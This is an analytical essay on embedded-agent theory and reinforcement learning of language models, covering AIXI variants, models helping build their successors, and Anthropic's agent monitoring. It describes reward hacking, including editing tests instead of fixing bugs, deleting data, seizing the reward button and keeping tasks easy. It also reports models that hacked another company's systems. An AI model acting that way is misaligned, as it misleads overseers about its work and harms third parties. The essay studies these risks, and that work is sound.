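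The reset creates a different risk. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for clearing a fault, and can do so by deleting a database, which works 95 percent of the time, or by repairing the database, which works 80 percent of the time. The training program restores the database after every episode, so deletion gets more reward on average and the policy gradient favours it. After deployment, nobody restores the database. The agent may be able to explain exactly what deletion does and still prefer it, because the reward never counted the lost data. Subtracting 0.5 for every deletion would reverse the preference, since deletion would then average 0.45 and repair 0.8. Unlike AIXI's mistake with the anvil, which comes from limits on what AIXI can believe, this mistake comes from an omission in the reward that a developer can correct after noticing it.

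AIXI by definition values only its inputs, because it maximises a reward number that arrives with each observation. Once it understands where the number comes from, its best plan may be to seize the reward button and stop anyone from taking it back. AIXI's defenders don't deny this, but they say its trainers could teach it early on not to try, as parents teach children, though keeping this up for long might be very hard.

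The definition of the reward does not determine what a network will pursue, because training strengthens whatever led to the reward. A model rewarded for passing tests might come to aim at working software, at passing tests, or at the reward itself, and all three could look the same during training. AIXI would work out in advance that seizing the reward button increases its reward. A network generally has to sample some form of tampering before training can reinforce it, or carry the idea over from its pretraining text or other tasks. Tampering is therefore less certain in a network than in AIXI, but also harder to rule out by reading the training code.

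The case about self-improvement has changed most since 2014. AIXI cannot represent that better hardware would make it reason better, so at most it would seek upgrades that its trainers reward. Its defenders add that hardware able to run AIXI, which is uncomputable, would need no upgrade. Bensinger concluded that Cartesian agents would not go through an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems improve themselves.

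Networks do not share this inability. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test in which a model is given code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Because people set the goal and the measure of success, the test shows skill at improving AI systems but not an inclination to do so. It is still evidence against the idea that a system trained from outside its world will be useless at building better versions of itself.

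### Where the fixed parts give way

Each item on the list of fixed things is an engineering arrangement, and developers sometimes relax it or fail to enforce it.

In the bug-fixing example, the test files might be in the project folder, where the agent can edit them. It could then earn the reward by changing a test instead of fixing the bug. The formula for the episode still holds, because the edit is another action and the rule that assigns rewards to episodes has not changed, though that rule differs from the one the developer intended. The policy gradient makes the edit more likely, as it would any action that led to a reward.

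An edit that outlasts the episode is worse. Suppose all episodes share one copy of the tests, and one rollout changes them so that everything passes. Every later response then earns a reward of 1, so GRPO stops learning. The model's earlier outputs have changed the reward function, which the episode formula doesn't allow for.

A reset can undo only what the training program controls. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another company. Resetting a test environment does not restore another company's servers. The models' conduct also affected OpenAI's training schedule through a human decision, and the formula does not include that route.

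Even if every item on the list stays intact, a model that knows it is being trained could influence the result through the outputs it samples, because training can reinforce only those.

Developers also rebuild the prompts or the reward from the model's outputs on purpose, as DeepSeek did when it retrained its reward model. Write x for a response to task q. The expected reward is

J(θ) = Σ P(q) · p_θ(x | q) · R(q, x),

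and if P and R depend on θ as well, the product rule gives

∇J = Σ ∇P · p_θ · R + Σ P · ∇p_θ · R + Σ P · p_θ · ∇R.

The policy gradient is the middle sum. The first sum would reward the model for making its tasks easier, and the last sum would reward it for making its judge more lenient. The training program leaves both out, just as the newspaper that retrains on each season's concerts leaves out its effect on ticket sales.

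Suppose a developer switches to harder tasks once the model solves 80 percent of the current ones. Staying at 79 percent might earn more reward over the whole run, but the policy gradient doesn't push the model to do this and keeps raising its accuracy on the current tasks. However, because the model's progress affects which tasks it sees, selection between whole runs could favour models that had kept their tasks easy, by the same mechanism that Krueger and colleagues found in populations of learners.

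### Models that help to build their successors

Other models increasingly write the update rule and the software, even though these seem the safest items on the list because a model in training normally has no access to them. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports, from the company's filing for its stock-market listing, that the figure was over 90 percent of contributions by September. The average engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

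These figures cover the whole codebase, so they don't measure how much of the model-training code Claude wrote. More direct evidence comes from an incident at Anthropic, when a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. In about two hours, Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that was causing the crashes, and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimated that the same work would have taken a person two to three days.

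Claude also contributes to the prompts and the scoring. The filing lists generating and processing training data among Claude's uses, along with running experiments, evaluations and safety audits. Anthropic calls this "closing the loop". Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports that the company says the process reduces the computing power it needs to train and run its models.

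Anthropic began publishing regular figures on this trend in September 2026, starting with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. One of them is an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude carries out. The scale runs from 0, for no AI involvement, to 5, for AI that finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without human involvement. At level 4, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude worked at that level in 26 percent of the research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. None of the work was at level 5.

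Most of this influence runs from one model to the next. The code, data and tests can all be fixed relative to the model in training, even if an earlier version of Claude wrote every line of them. The same is true of a web corpus that contains text from older chatbots. But a change to the update rule or the reward check has more influence than a paragraph on the web, because it affects every step of the run and the paragraph is only a tiny part of the next corpus.

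The choice of goals is increasingly what remains outside the model. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work and designed every experiment themselves, though their method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, which correspond to the prompt and the reward function in the earlier list.

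This part seems to be shrinking too. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64 percent of the time. For the best model of November 2025, the figure was 51 percent. Because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people had chosen badly, the result can't show that the model has better judgement overall, but the improvement over five months is informative.

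Anthropic relies on monitoring to keep its many agents within bounds. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 were active at any one time in August on the company's main internal platform. An automated monitor screens every action before it takes effect. That month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or more than 21,000 in total. A second system reviews records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated checks, of which about 50 reach a person, according to Mint. Permissions and review therefore separate these agents from the training systems they work on.

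### Two places to draw the line

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) uses "Cartesian" for a different division, between a learned model and its runtime, the software that assembles prompts, stores memories, carries out the model's commands, and controls when to retry or stop. The model has information about these operations only if the runtime writes it into the context. For instance, the model can plan around a limit of three failed attempts only if its prompt mentions that limit.

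On this definition, a model trained on a fixed corpus and a model trained by reinforcement learning are equally Cartesian if the same software surrounds them. In animal nervous systems, by contrast, prediction developed to help control a body, and the circuits that predict constantly exchange signals with those that move muscles. An agent's memories and plans have to pass through text instead. Developers can log that text and restrict the actions it triggers, but small changes in its format can alter the agent's behaviour, and a clumsy interface can make a model look less able than it is. Training on the model's own actions reduces some errors, but it leaves permissions, stored memory and stopping rules outside the network.

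This seems right about control, but it doesn't settle the causal question, because two models with identical runtimes can differ in whether their outputs entered their training data. The runtime's location also matters less if the model helped write it. For example, a retry limit that Claude chose last month is outside the network but depends on Claude's earlier choice.

On another 2026 view, which applies Demski and Garrabrant's account of embedded agents to language models, the boundary is clean only within a single session with a user. During a session, the parameters stay the same, the context holds everything the model observes, and nothing passes to other users' sessions. Over a longer period, developers train new models on some of those conversations, people act on the answers, and the computing power used to answer questions is not available for training. Language models are closest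 to AIXI, on this view, in that they have no special training in reasoning about themselves and do not yet improve themselves. The claim that they do not yet improve themselves is already hard to maintain without qualification, given how much of its successors' development Claude now does.

The two views are compatible because one divides a system into components and the other divides its history into periods. The parameters stay fixed during an episode of reinforcement learning, as they do during a session, but training updates them directly afterwards rather than in a new generation of models. Tools can also let a model change its own later inputs within a session. A chatbot that answers a question about eclipses leaves little behind except what its user remembers, but an agent with internet access can edit a public web page in the morning and read its own edit as evidence in the afternoon.

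## Theories of universal induction that predict the reasoner's own actions

Solomonoff's bound on total excess loss, log₂(1/w) bits for a source with starting weight w, holds only if the true source is among the predictor's hypotheses. When an agent's own actions are part of the data, the source is the world and the agent together. An agent that uses Solomonoff's mixture to choose its actions is uncomputable, like AIXI, so in general no program in the mixture describes the world and the agent together. The true source then has no starting weight, and the bound does not apply.

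Game theorists call the missing condition a grain of truth, meaning that a reasoner's starting beliefs give the truth a positive probability. Adding the missing agent to the list doesn't help, because the agent's choices depend on the list. A longer list produces a different agent, which may also be missing.

### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter examined what happens if one ignores this difficulty and applies Solomonoff's mixture to actions and percepts as a single sequence. They call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Like AIXI, it plans for the highest expected reward, but it predicts percepts using the mixture over the single sequence. A language model treats the two sides of a conversation in much the same way, as one sequence to predict.

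Write h for the history so far and a for an action that the agent is considering. When joint AIXI predicts the next percept, the weight of hypothesis ν is

w_ν(ha) = w_ν · ν(ha) / ξ(ha),

where w_ν is its starting weight, ν(ha) is the probability it gave to everything up to and including a, and ξ is the mixture. In ordinary AIXI only the percepts affect the weights. Here ν(ha) also has a factor for every past action and one for a itself, so a hypothesis gains weight by predicting what the agent does.

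Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. Under the first, the agent pulls the left lever 80 percent of the time and gets a reward whichever lever it pulls. Under the second, it pulls the left lever 20 percent of the time and never gets a reward. The choice of lever doesn't affect the reward under either hypothesis. AIXI expects a reward with probability 0.5 from either lever. Joint AIXI expects one with probability 0.8 from the left lever and 0.2 from the right, so it pulls the left one.

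Wyeth and Hutter show how much damage this can do in a simple world where each percept copies the action just before it. AIXI's mixture contains the copying rule, which is right whatever the actions are, so AIXI's total loss on the percepts stays below a fixed number of bits. But for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's predictor infinitely often gives the correct percept a probability below some fixed level less than 1, so its total loss on the percepts grows without limit.

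Their positive result is for a slightly modified predictor, the normalised Solomonoff mixture. The probabilities that the original mixture gives to 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop printing. Normalising rescales them to add up to 1. If the correct bit has probability 0.6 and the wrong one 0.01, normalising raises the correct bit's probability to about 0.98. The probability that the normalised mixture gives to the correct percept approaches 1 in every computable deterministic world, for every sequence of actions.

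The copying world is one of those worlds, so the two results together show that, in the long run, the original predictor keeps assigning the lost probability to the possibility that the sequence ends. If that probability went to the wrong percept instead, rescaling would not remove it. This failure is less alarming than learning the wrong rule, though an agent that keeps expecting its world to stop might still plan badly.

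The positive result gives no bound on how long learning takes, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to worlds that involve chance. The negative result depends on an adversary choosing the actions. Like the generator that contradicts its predictor, this adversary exploits the mixture's weaknesses, but it controls only the actions. Joint AIXI picks its own actions by planning and may never produce the bad sequence. Nobody has shown whether it behaves well in ordinary worlds.

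Suwandi notes that modelling actions and responses jointly does not by itself give a model the guarantees of one that takes actions as inputs. A language model's low loss on whole transcripts is therefore not enough to show that it predicts the effects of its own actions well.

### Reflective oracles

One way to restore the agent to its own list of hypotheses is to use a reflective oracle. An oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions no program can answer, and a reflective oracle answers questions about machines that can consult the same oracle, including the agent. An ordinary oracle answers questions only about programs that can't consult it, which would leave the agent out. Given a machine and a number q, the reflective oracle answers whether the machine outputs 1 with a probability greater than q. If the probability is exactly q, it may answer at random.

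The oracle's random answers prevent a contradiction. A machine could query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were above one half, the oracle would answer yes and the machine would always output 0. If it were below, the oracle would answer no and the machine would always output 1. Both cases are impossible, so the probability must be exactly one half, and the oracle answers yes half the time. A predictor with access to the oracle can correctly forecast one half.

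Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, used such an oracle to define a reflective version of AIXI. Its hypotheses include worlds that contain agents as powerful as itself, and if the true world is one of them, the usual guarantees hold again. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends this to games by constructing a class of strategies that has a grain of truth for any computable game. Even if the players don't know the game's rules at the start, some strategies in the class converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a little by changing strategy alone.

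At least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses at each of its answers that eventually settles on the right one, although nobody can tell when it has settled. Exact AIXI is not limit-computable, so reflective AIXI, which can represent itself, is in this sense easier to approximate. For this reason, Wyeth and Hutter think reflective AIXI is an excellent and perhaps underrated approach.

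This approach is quite idealised. The agents must share one oracle, which selects one set of beliefs for all of them when several would be consistent. In the bank-run example, three different forecasts would each prove accurate, but real depositors have no device that tells everyone which to expect. The oracle also gives definite answers about computations that never finish, and those answers need not depend on how simple the computations are. Like the original AIXI, reflective AIXI has unlimited computing power.

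### Self-AIXI

AIXI has to search through every possible future to plan. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya et al., 2023) proposes Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own later actions instead. Self-AIXI has a mixture over environments, whose weights change only with percepts, and a mixture over policies, whose weights change only with the agent's own actions. The policy mixture therefore serves as the agent's model of itself.

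At each step, the agent calculates how much reward it expects from each action if it afterwards behaves as its self-model predicts, and takes the best one. That action becomes data for the self-model, which gradually learns to predict these improved choices. As the self-model gets better at forecasting the agent's later behaviour, the agent chooses better actions. MuZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, similarly trains a network to predict the moves that its own search selects.

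Self-AIXI avoids the problem with the levers because its actions change only its self-model. Catt and colleagues prove that its performance approaches AIXI's if the true environment is in the environment class, the agent's own policy is among the policies it considers, and the agent is "sensible off-policy", which roughly means that its mistakes don't grow too fast when it departs from its usual policy. They also compared practical approximations of the two agents in five environments. The approximation of Self-AIXI did better in three and equally well in the other two.

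Catt and colleagues left open how to build a class of policies that contains Self-AIXI's own. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* constructs such a class using reflective oracles. Catt and colleagues had also conjectured that the other condition holds except in some exotic classes of environments, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) disproved this. It constructs a computable environment and a way of measuring program length for which the agent never converges to the best policy, even though its own policy is among its hypotheses.

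An agent can miss a larger reward because its self-model mispredicts what it would do. Suppose the agent can take 1 point now, or enter a room where pressing a button earns 10 points. If its self-model gives only a 5 percent chance that it would press the button, entering looks worth half a point, so it takes the 1 point. It would in fact press the button once inside, but it never enters. A long record of choosing the highest-valued action in other situations should raise the predicted chance of pressing above 10 percent, and the agent will then enter, unless its prior against pressing is too strong for that record to overcome.

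Planning two steps ahead would solve this example, but the counterexample from Meulemans and colleagues applies to any fixed number of steps. They prove convergence for agents whose planning depth keeps growing and whose approximation errors shrink toward zero. Increasing the planning depth gives up some of the appeal of Self-AIXI, which was meant to replace long searches with learning.

### Learning only from the world's responses

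In *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026), each hypothesis is a program that generates a complete interaction, including the actions, as in joint AIXI. But the weights follow the intervention rule from the 2021 work on self-delusion, which Pedro Ortega also led, so only the world's responses change them. In the lever example, the two hypotheses still have equal weight after the reasoner pulls the left lever.

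In an aside, Wyeth and Hutter describe a mixture that follows essentially the same rule. They show that it gives every sequence of percepts at least as much probability as AIXI's mixture does, up to a constant factor. Updating only on percepts therefore removes the failure in the copying world, whatever the actions are.

Ortega's agent acts by sampling from its forecast of its next action, not by planning or maximising reward. This is the same as picking a program at random according to the current weights and doing what that program would do. But two programs can predict the same responses from the world while choosing different actions. The agent then has no way to learn which program to favour, because its own actions don't count as evidence.

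Demonstrations can decide between them. Suppose an agent faces a stream of questions, and a coin flip determines whether the world or the agent supplies each answer. The agent commits to its forecast before it knows the result of the flip. Answers from the world are ordinary observations, so they change the weights. Ortega defines the target behaviour as the answers the world would have supplied on the agent's turns.

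The proof has two steps. The world's answers are part of the world's output, so the agent's total excess loss on them can't exceed the usual bound, which depends only on the starting weight of the true program. And since the coin flip doesn't depend on the answer, the agent's expected error is the same whether a given slot goes to the agent or to the world. If the chance that a slot goes to the agent is ρ, then

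total expected divergence ≤ ρ/(1 − ρ) · log(1/w),

where w is the starting weight of the true program and the divergence measures how far the agent's action probabilities are from the target's. (If ρ varies, the largest value of the ratio takes its place.)

Suppose the program that generates the whole stream of questions and answers is 1,000 bits long, and each question has one correct answer. If the agent answers half the questions and sees demonstrated answers to the rest, it is expected to give at most 693 wrong answers over an infinite run. If it answers nine tenths of them, the limit rises to about 6,240, because it sees fewer demonstrations for each answer it gives. The demonstrations can show any computable behaviour, including that of a reward-maximising planner.

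The guarantee fails if the slots that the world fills are unrepresentative. A teacher who looks at each answer and reveals only the easy ones would break it. So would a bell that rings before every question the agent has to answer itself, because every earlier answer after a bell would be the agent's own. The agent can't learn from its own answers, so it would have no evidence about what to do when the bell rings. Unlike counterfactual teaching, the 2021 remedy, this one doesn't need an expert to comment on the learner's attempts, but the agent must not be able to tell when it is about to have to answer by itself.

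Ortega says explicitly that the theory offers neither optimal reward nor safety. It bounds how far the agent's behavior can be from what the world would have produced, so an agent that learns from reckless demonstrations should become reckless. The agent can learn what an action does only by trying it or seeing someone else try it.

### Agents that meet their copies

Meulemans and colleagues think there are good reasons to count an agent's actions as evidence. In their theory, each hypothesis is a "universe", a program that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts, and both change the hypotheses' weights. Joint AIXI works the same way, but their theory adds a grain of truth, using either a reflective oracle or a new device, the reflective universal inductor. The inductor is a mixture over machines that can query an oracle for that same mixture's predictions. They prove that at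 least one such mixture exists.

The new device avoids the arbitrary treatment of computations that never finish, but machines using it may query it only a limited number of times for each bit they output, which rules out exact planning over an infinite future. With either device, if the true universe is on the list, the agent's predictions of its own actions and of the world converge to the truth, even if the world contains other agents that are learning at the same time.

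The grain of truth also changes the effects of self-delusion. In the prize-or-frog game, all of the model's hypotheses assumed that an informed player makes the choice. An agent whose hypotheses include the true universe also has one in which the player is ignorant. It might overrate its choices at first, but the first frog would rule out the hypotheses with an informed player, and its predictions would become accurate along the path it actually follows.

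Treating actions as evidence matters most when the world contains similar agents. Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma once against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. Standard game theory recommends defecting, which earns more whatever the other player does. But when an agent that conditions on its own action considers cooperating, it discards every universe in which it defects, and in the remaining universes its copy cooperates too. It expects 3 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

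The resemblance need not be perfect. If the agent thinks the other player will make the same choice with probability s, cooperating is worth 3s and defecting 5 − 4s. Cooperating is better if s is above 5/7, or about 71 percent.

An agent with Solomonoff's weights starts with some expectation that other agents in its universe resemble it. Two unrelated programs of 1,000 bits each take about 2,000 bits to describe, but two copies of one program take little more than 1,000. Universes whose inhabitants share code are therefore simpler and get more weight. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this links an agent's beliefs about itself to its beliefs about the world, whichever programming language defines the weights, and that the link can be arbitrarily strong.

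This is an old dispute in decision theory. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news, and causal decision theory recommends the one with the best effects. A causal theorist would say that the agent loses points by cooperating, because its choice has no causal effect on the copy's. Meulemans and colleagues reply that an embedded agent's decision is an event in the universe it is predicting, so treating it as an intervention from outside discards useful information. That seems right about prediction, but it is less clear that it settles how to choose, because the causal theorist can accept the same forecasts and still object to choosing actions on that basis.

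The approach also creates a new way to get stuck. An agent may believe that departing from its routine would be strong evidence that it lives in a universe with very little reward, so it never departs and never learns that it was wrong. Meulemans and colleagues show that for any deterministic policy and environment, some starting beliefs make that policy look best. AIXI can get stuck in a similar way by fearing what an action would cause, but this agent may avoid an action because of what it would reveal, even if the action itself would cause no harm. Trying actions at random would correct such beliefs, but it could also destroy the agent, even one that doesn't have the anvil problem.

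### Which theory fits a language model

The theories differ mainly in three respects.

| Agent | Do its actions change its beliefs about the world? | How does it choose? | Is its own policy among its hypotheses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | No | Full planning | No |
| Joint AIXI | Yes | Full planning | No |
| Reflective AIXI | No | Full planning | Yes, through an oracle |
| Self-AIXI | No | One step of improvement on its predicted behaviour | Assumed |
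| Ortega's agent | No | Sampling from its own forecast | Not required |
| Embedded agent | Yes | Planning one or more steps ahead | Yes, through an oracle |

A pretrained model that acts combines parts of two of these theories. Like Ortega's agent, it chooses actions by sampling the continuation it predicts, with no reward and no separate planner. But it updates as joint AIXI does, treating every token in its context as evidence, including its own. Ortega's theory is the closest match overall, and Ortega thinks it fits language models unusually well. But the mismatch is serious, because a base model breaks the rule on which the theory's guarantee depends.

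The coin flip has only a rough counterpart. In pretraining the world fills every slot, while in use the model fills the slots in its own turns. Contexts containing the model's own earlier tokens occur only in use, so they could work like the bell. The base model that G. and Lindsey studied did not react differently to its own text, but its fine-tuned successors did.

For a model after reinforcement learning, the best match is probably an agent that predicts actions and percepts as one sequence and improves on its predicted behaviour one step at a time. AIXI researchers have suggested that such an agent may model language-model agents more closely than AIXI does. The embedded agent of Meulemans and colleagues has this form when it plans a single step ahead. It compares each action's expected reward with the reward it would expect if it carried on as predicted. GRPO similarly computes a response's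 advantage by comparing its reward with the average for the current policy.

GRPO only loosely resembles this theoretical agent, which picks the best action and then learns to predict that it will do so. GRPO changes the action probabilities directly and only slightly. Those probabilities are the network's policy, so its forecast of its own next token is automatically right. Its forecasts of the world can still be wrong. The gradient for an episode contains only the terms for the model's actions, so nothing in it rewards the model for predicting what a tool will return or a user will say next.

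Meulemans and colleagues object that developers build an excellent predictor but treat it as a "mere initialization" for a policy. Training then reinforces whatever worked in past rollouts. That may be good enough when the task stays the same, but other agents learn and change, and a model that used its predictions could prepare for what they will do next. The researchers would rather keep the predictor, let it forecast its own future behaviour along with everyone else's, and choose actions based on those forecasts.

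The complaint is fair for a training run that optimises reward alone, but less fair when developers penalise departures from the starting model, because the pretrained predictor is then part of the target throughout training. No network yet does what Meulemans and colleagues want. Their agent updates exact probabilities over a single continuous lifetime, whereas developers train networks by gradient descent on many separate episodes. Meulemans and colleagues consider reliable prediction by networks in a changing world an open problem. Their convergence proofs also don't cover agents that reason in writing before they act.

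### What unlimited computation hides

All these agents have exact predictions from their mixtures. Suwandi asks what happens to an agent that plans with an approximation. Write η for the predictor's excess log-loss on its training data and w for the prior weight of the environment that it faces. Write κ for the largest ratio between how often the agent reaches a situation and how often the policy that collected the data reached it. The total squared prediction error is then at most

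2 ln 2 · (log₂(1/w) + κη/w).

For an environment with a weight of one in 1,000 and an excess loss of 0.001 bits, the bound is about 15 if the agent behaves as the data-collecting policy did. If the agent reaches some situation 1,000 times as often as that policy did, the bound rises to about 1,400. Suwandi proves that errors of this order occur in infinitely many environments. Planning tends to make these errors worse, because a planner looks for actions with high predicted reward, and some of those predictions are high only because the model is wrong.

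Collecting data with the agent's current policy brings κ down to 1, but this doesn't fully solve the problem, because a network can predict accurately along the paths the agent takes and still misjudge the value of other paths. A guarantee for the exact mixture therefore doesn't automatically apply to a network that approximates it well on average.

Like AIXI, Reflective AIXI has unlimited computation, so better hardware would not help it. Wyeth and Hutter regard this unlimited computation as its main limitation, because it is unclear how such an agent would treat recursive self-improvement.

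These agents also gain nothing from thinking for longer. Meulemans and colleagues point out that written reasoning would be redundant for their ideal agent because it adds computation but no new observations. A language model that works out 37 times 43 on the page, however, may form a justified new belief that the answer is 1,591. Its own tokens are useful evidence about arithmetic, though they would not be evidence about which box held a prize. Neither joint AIXI's rule nor Ortega's distinguishes the two cases, because an agent with unlimited computation has nothing left to learn about arithmetic.
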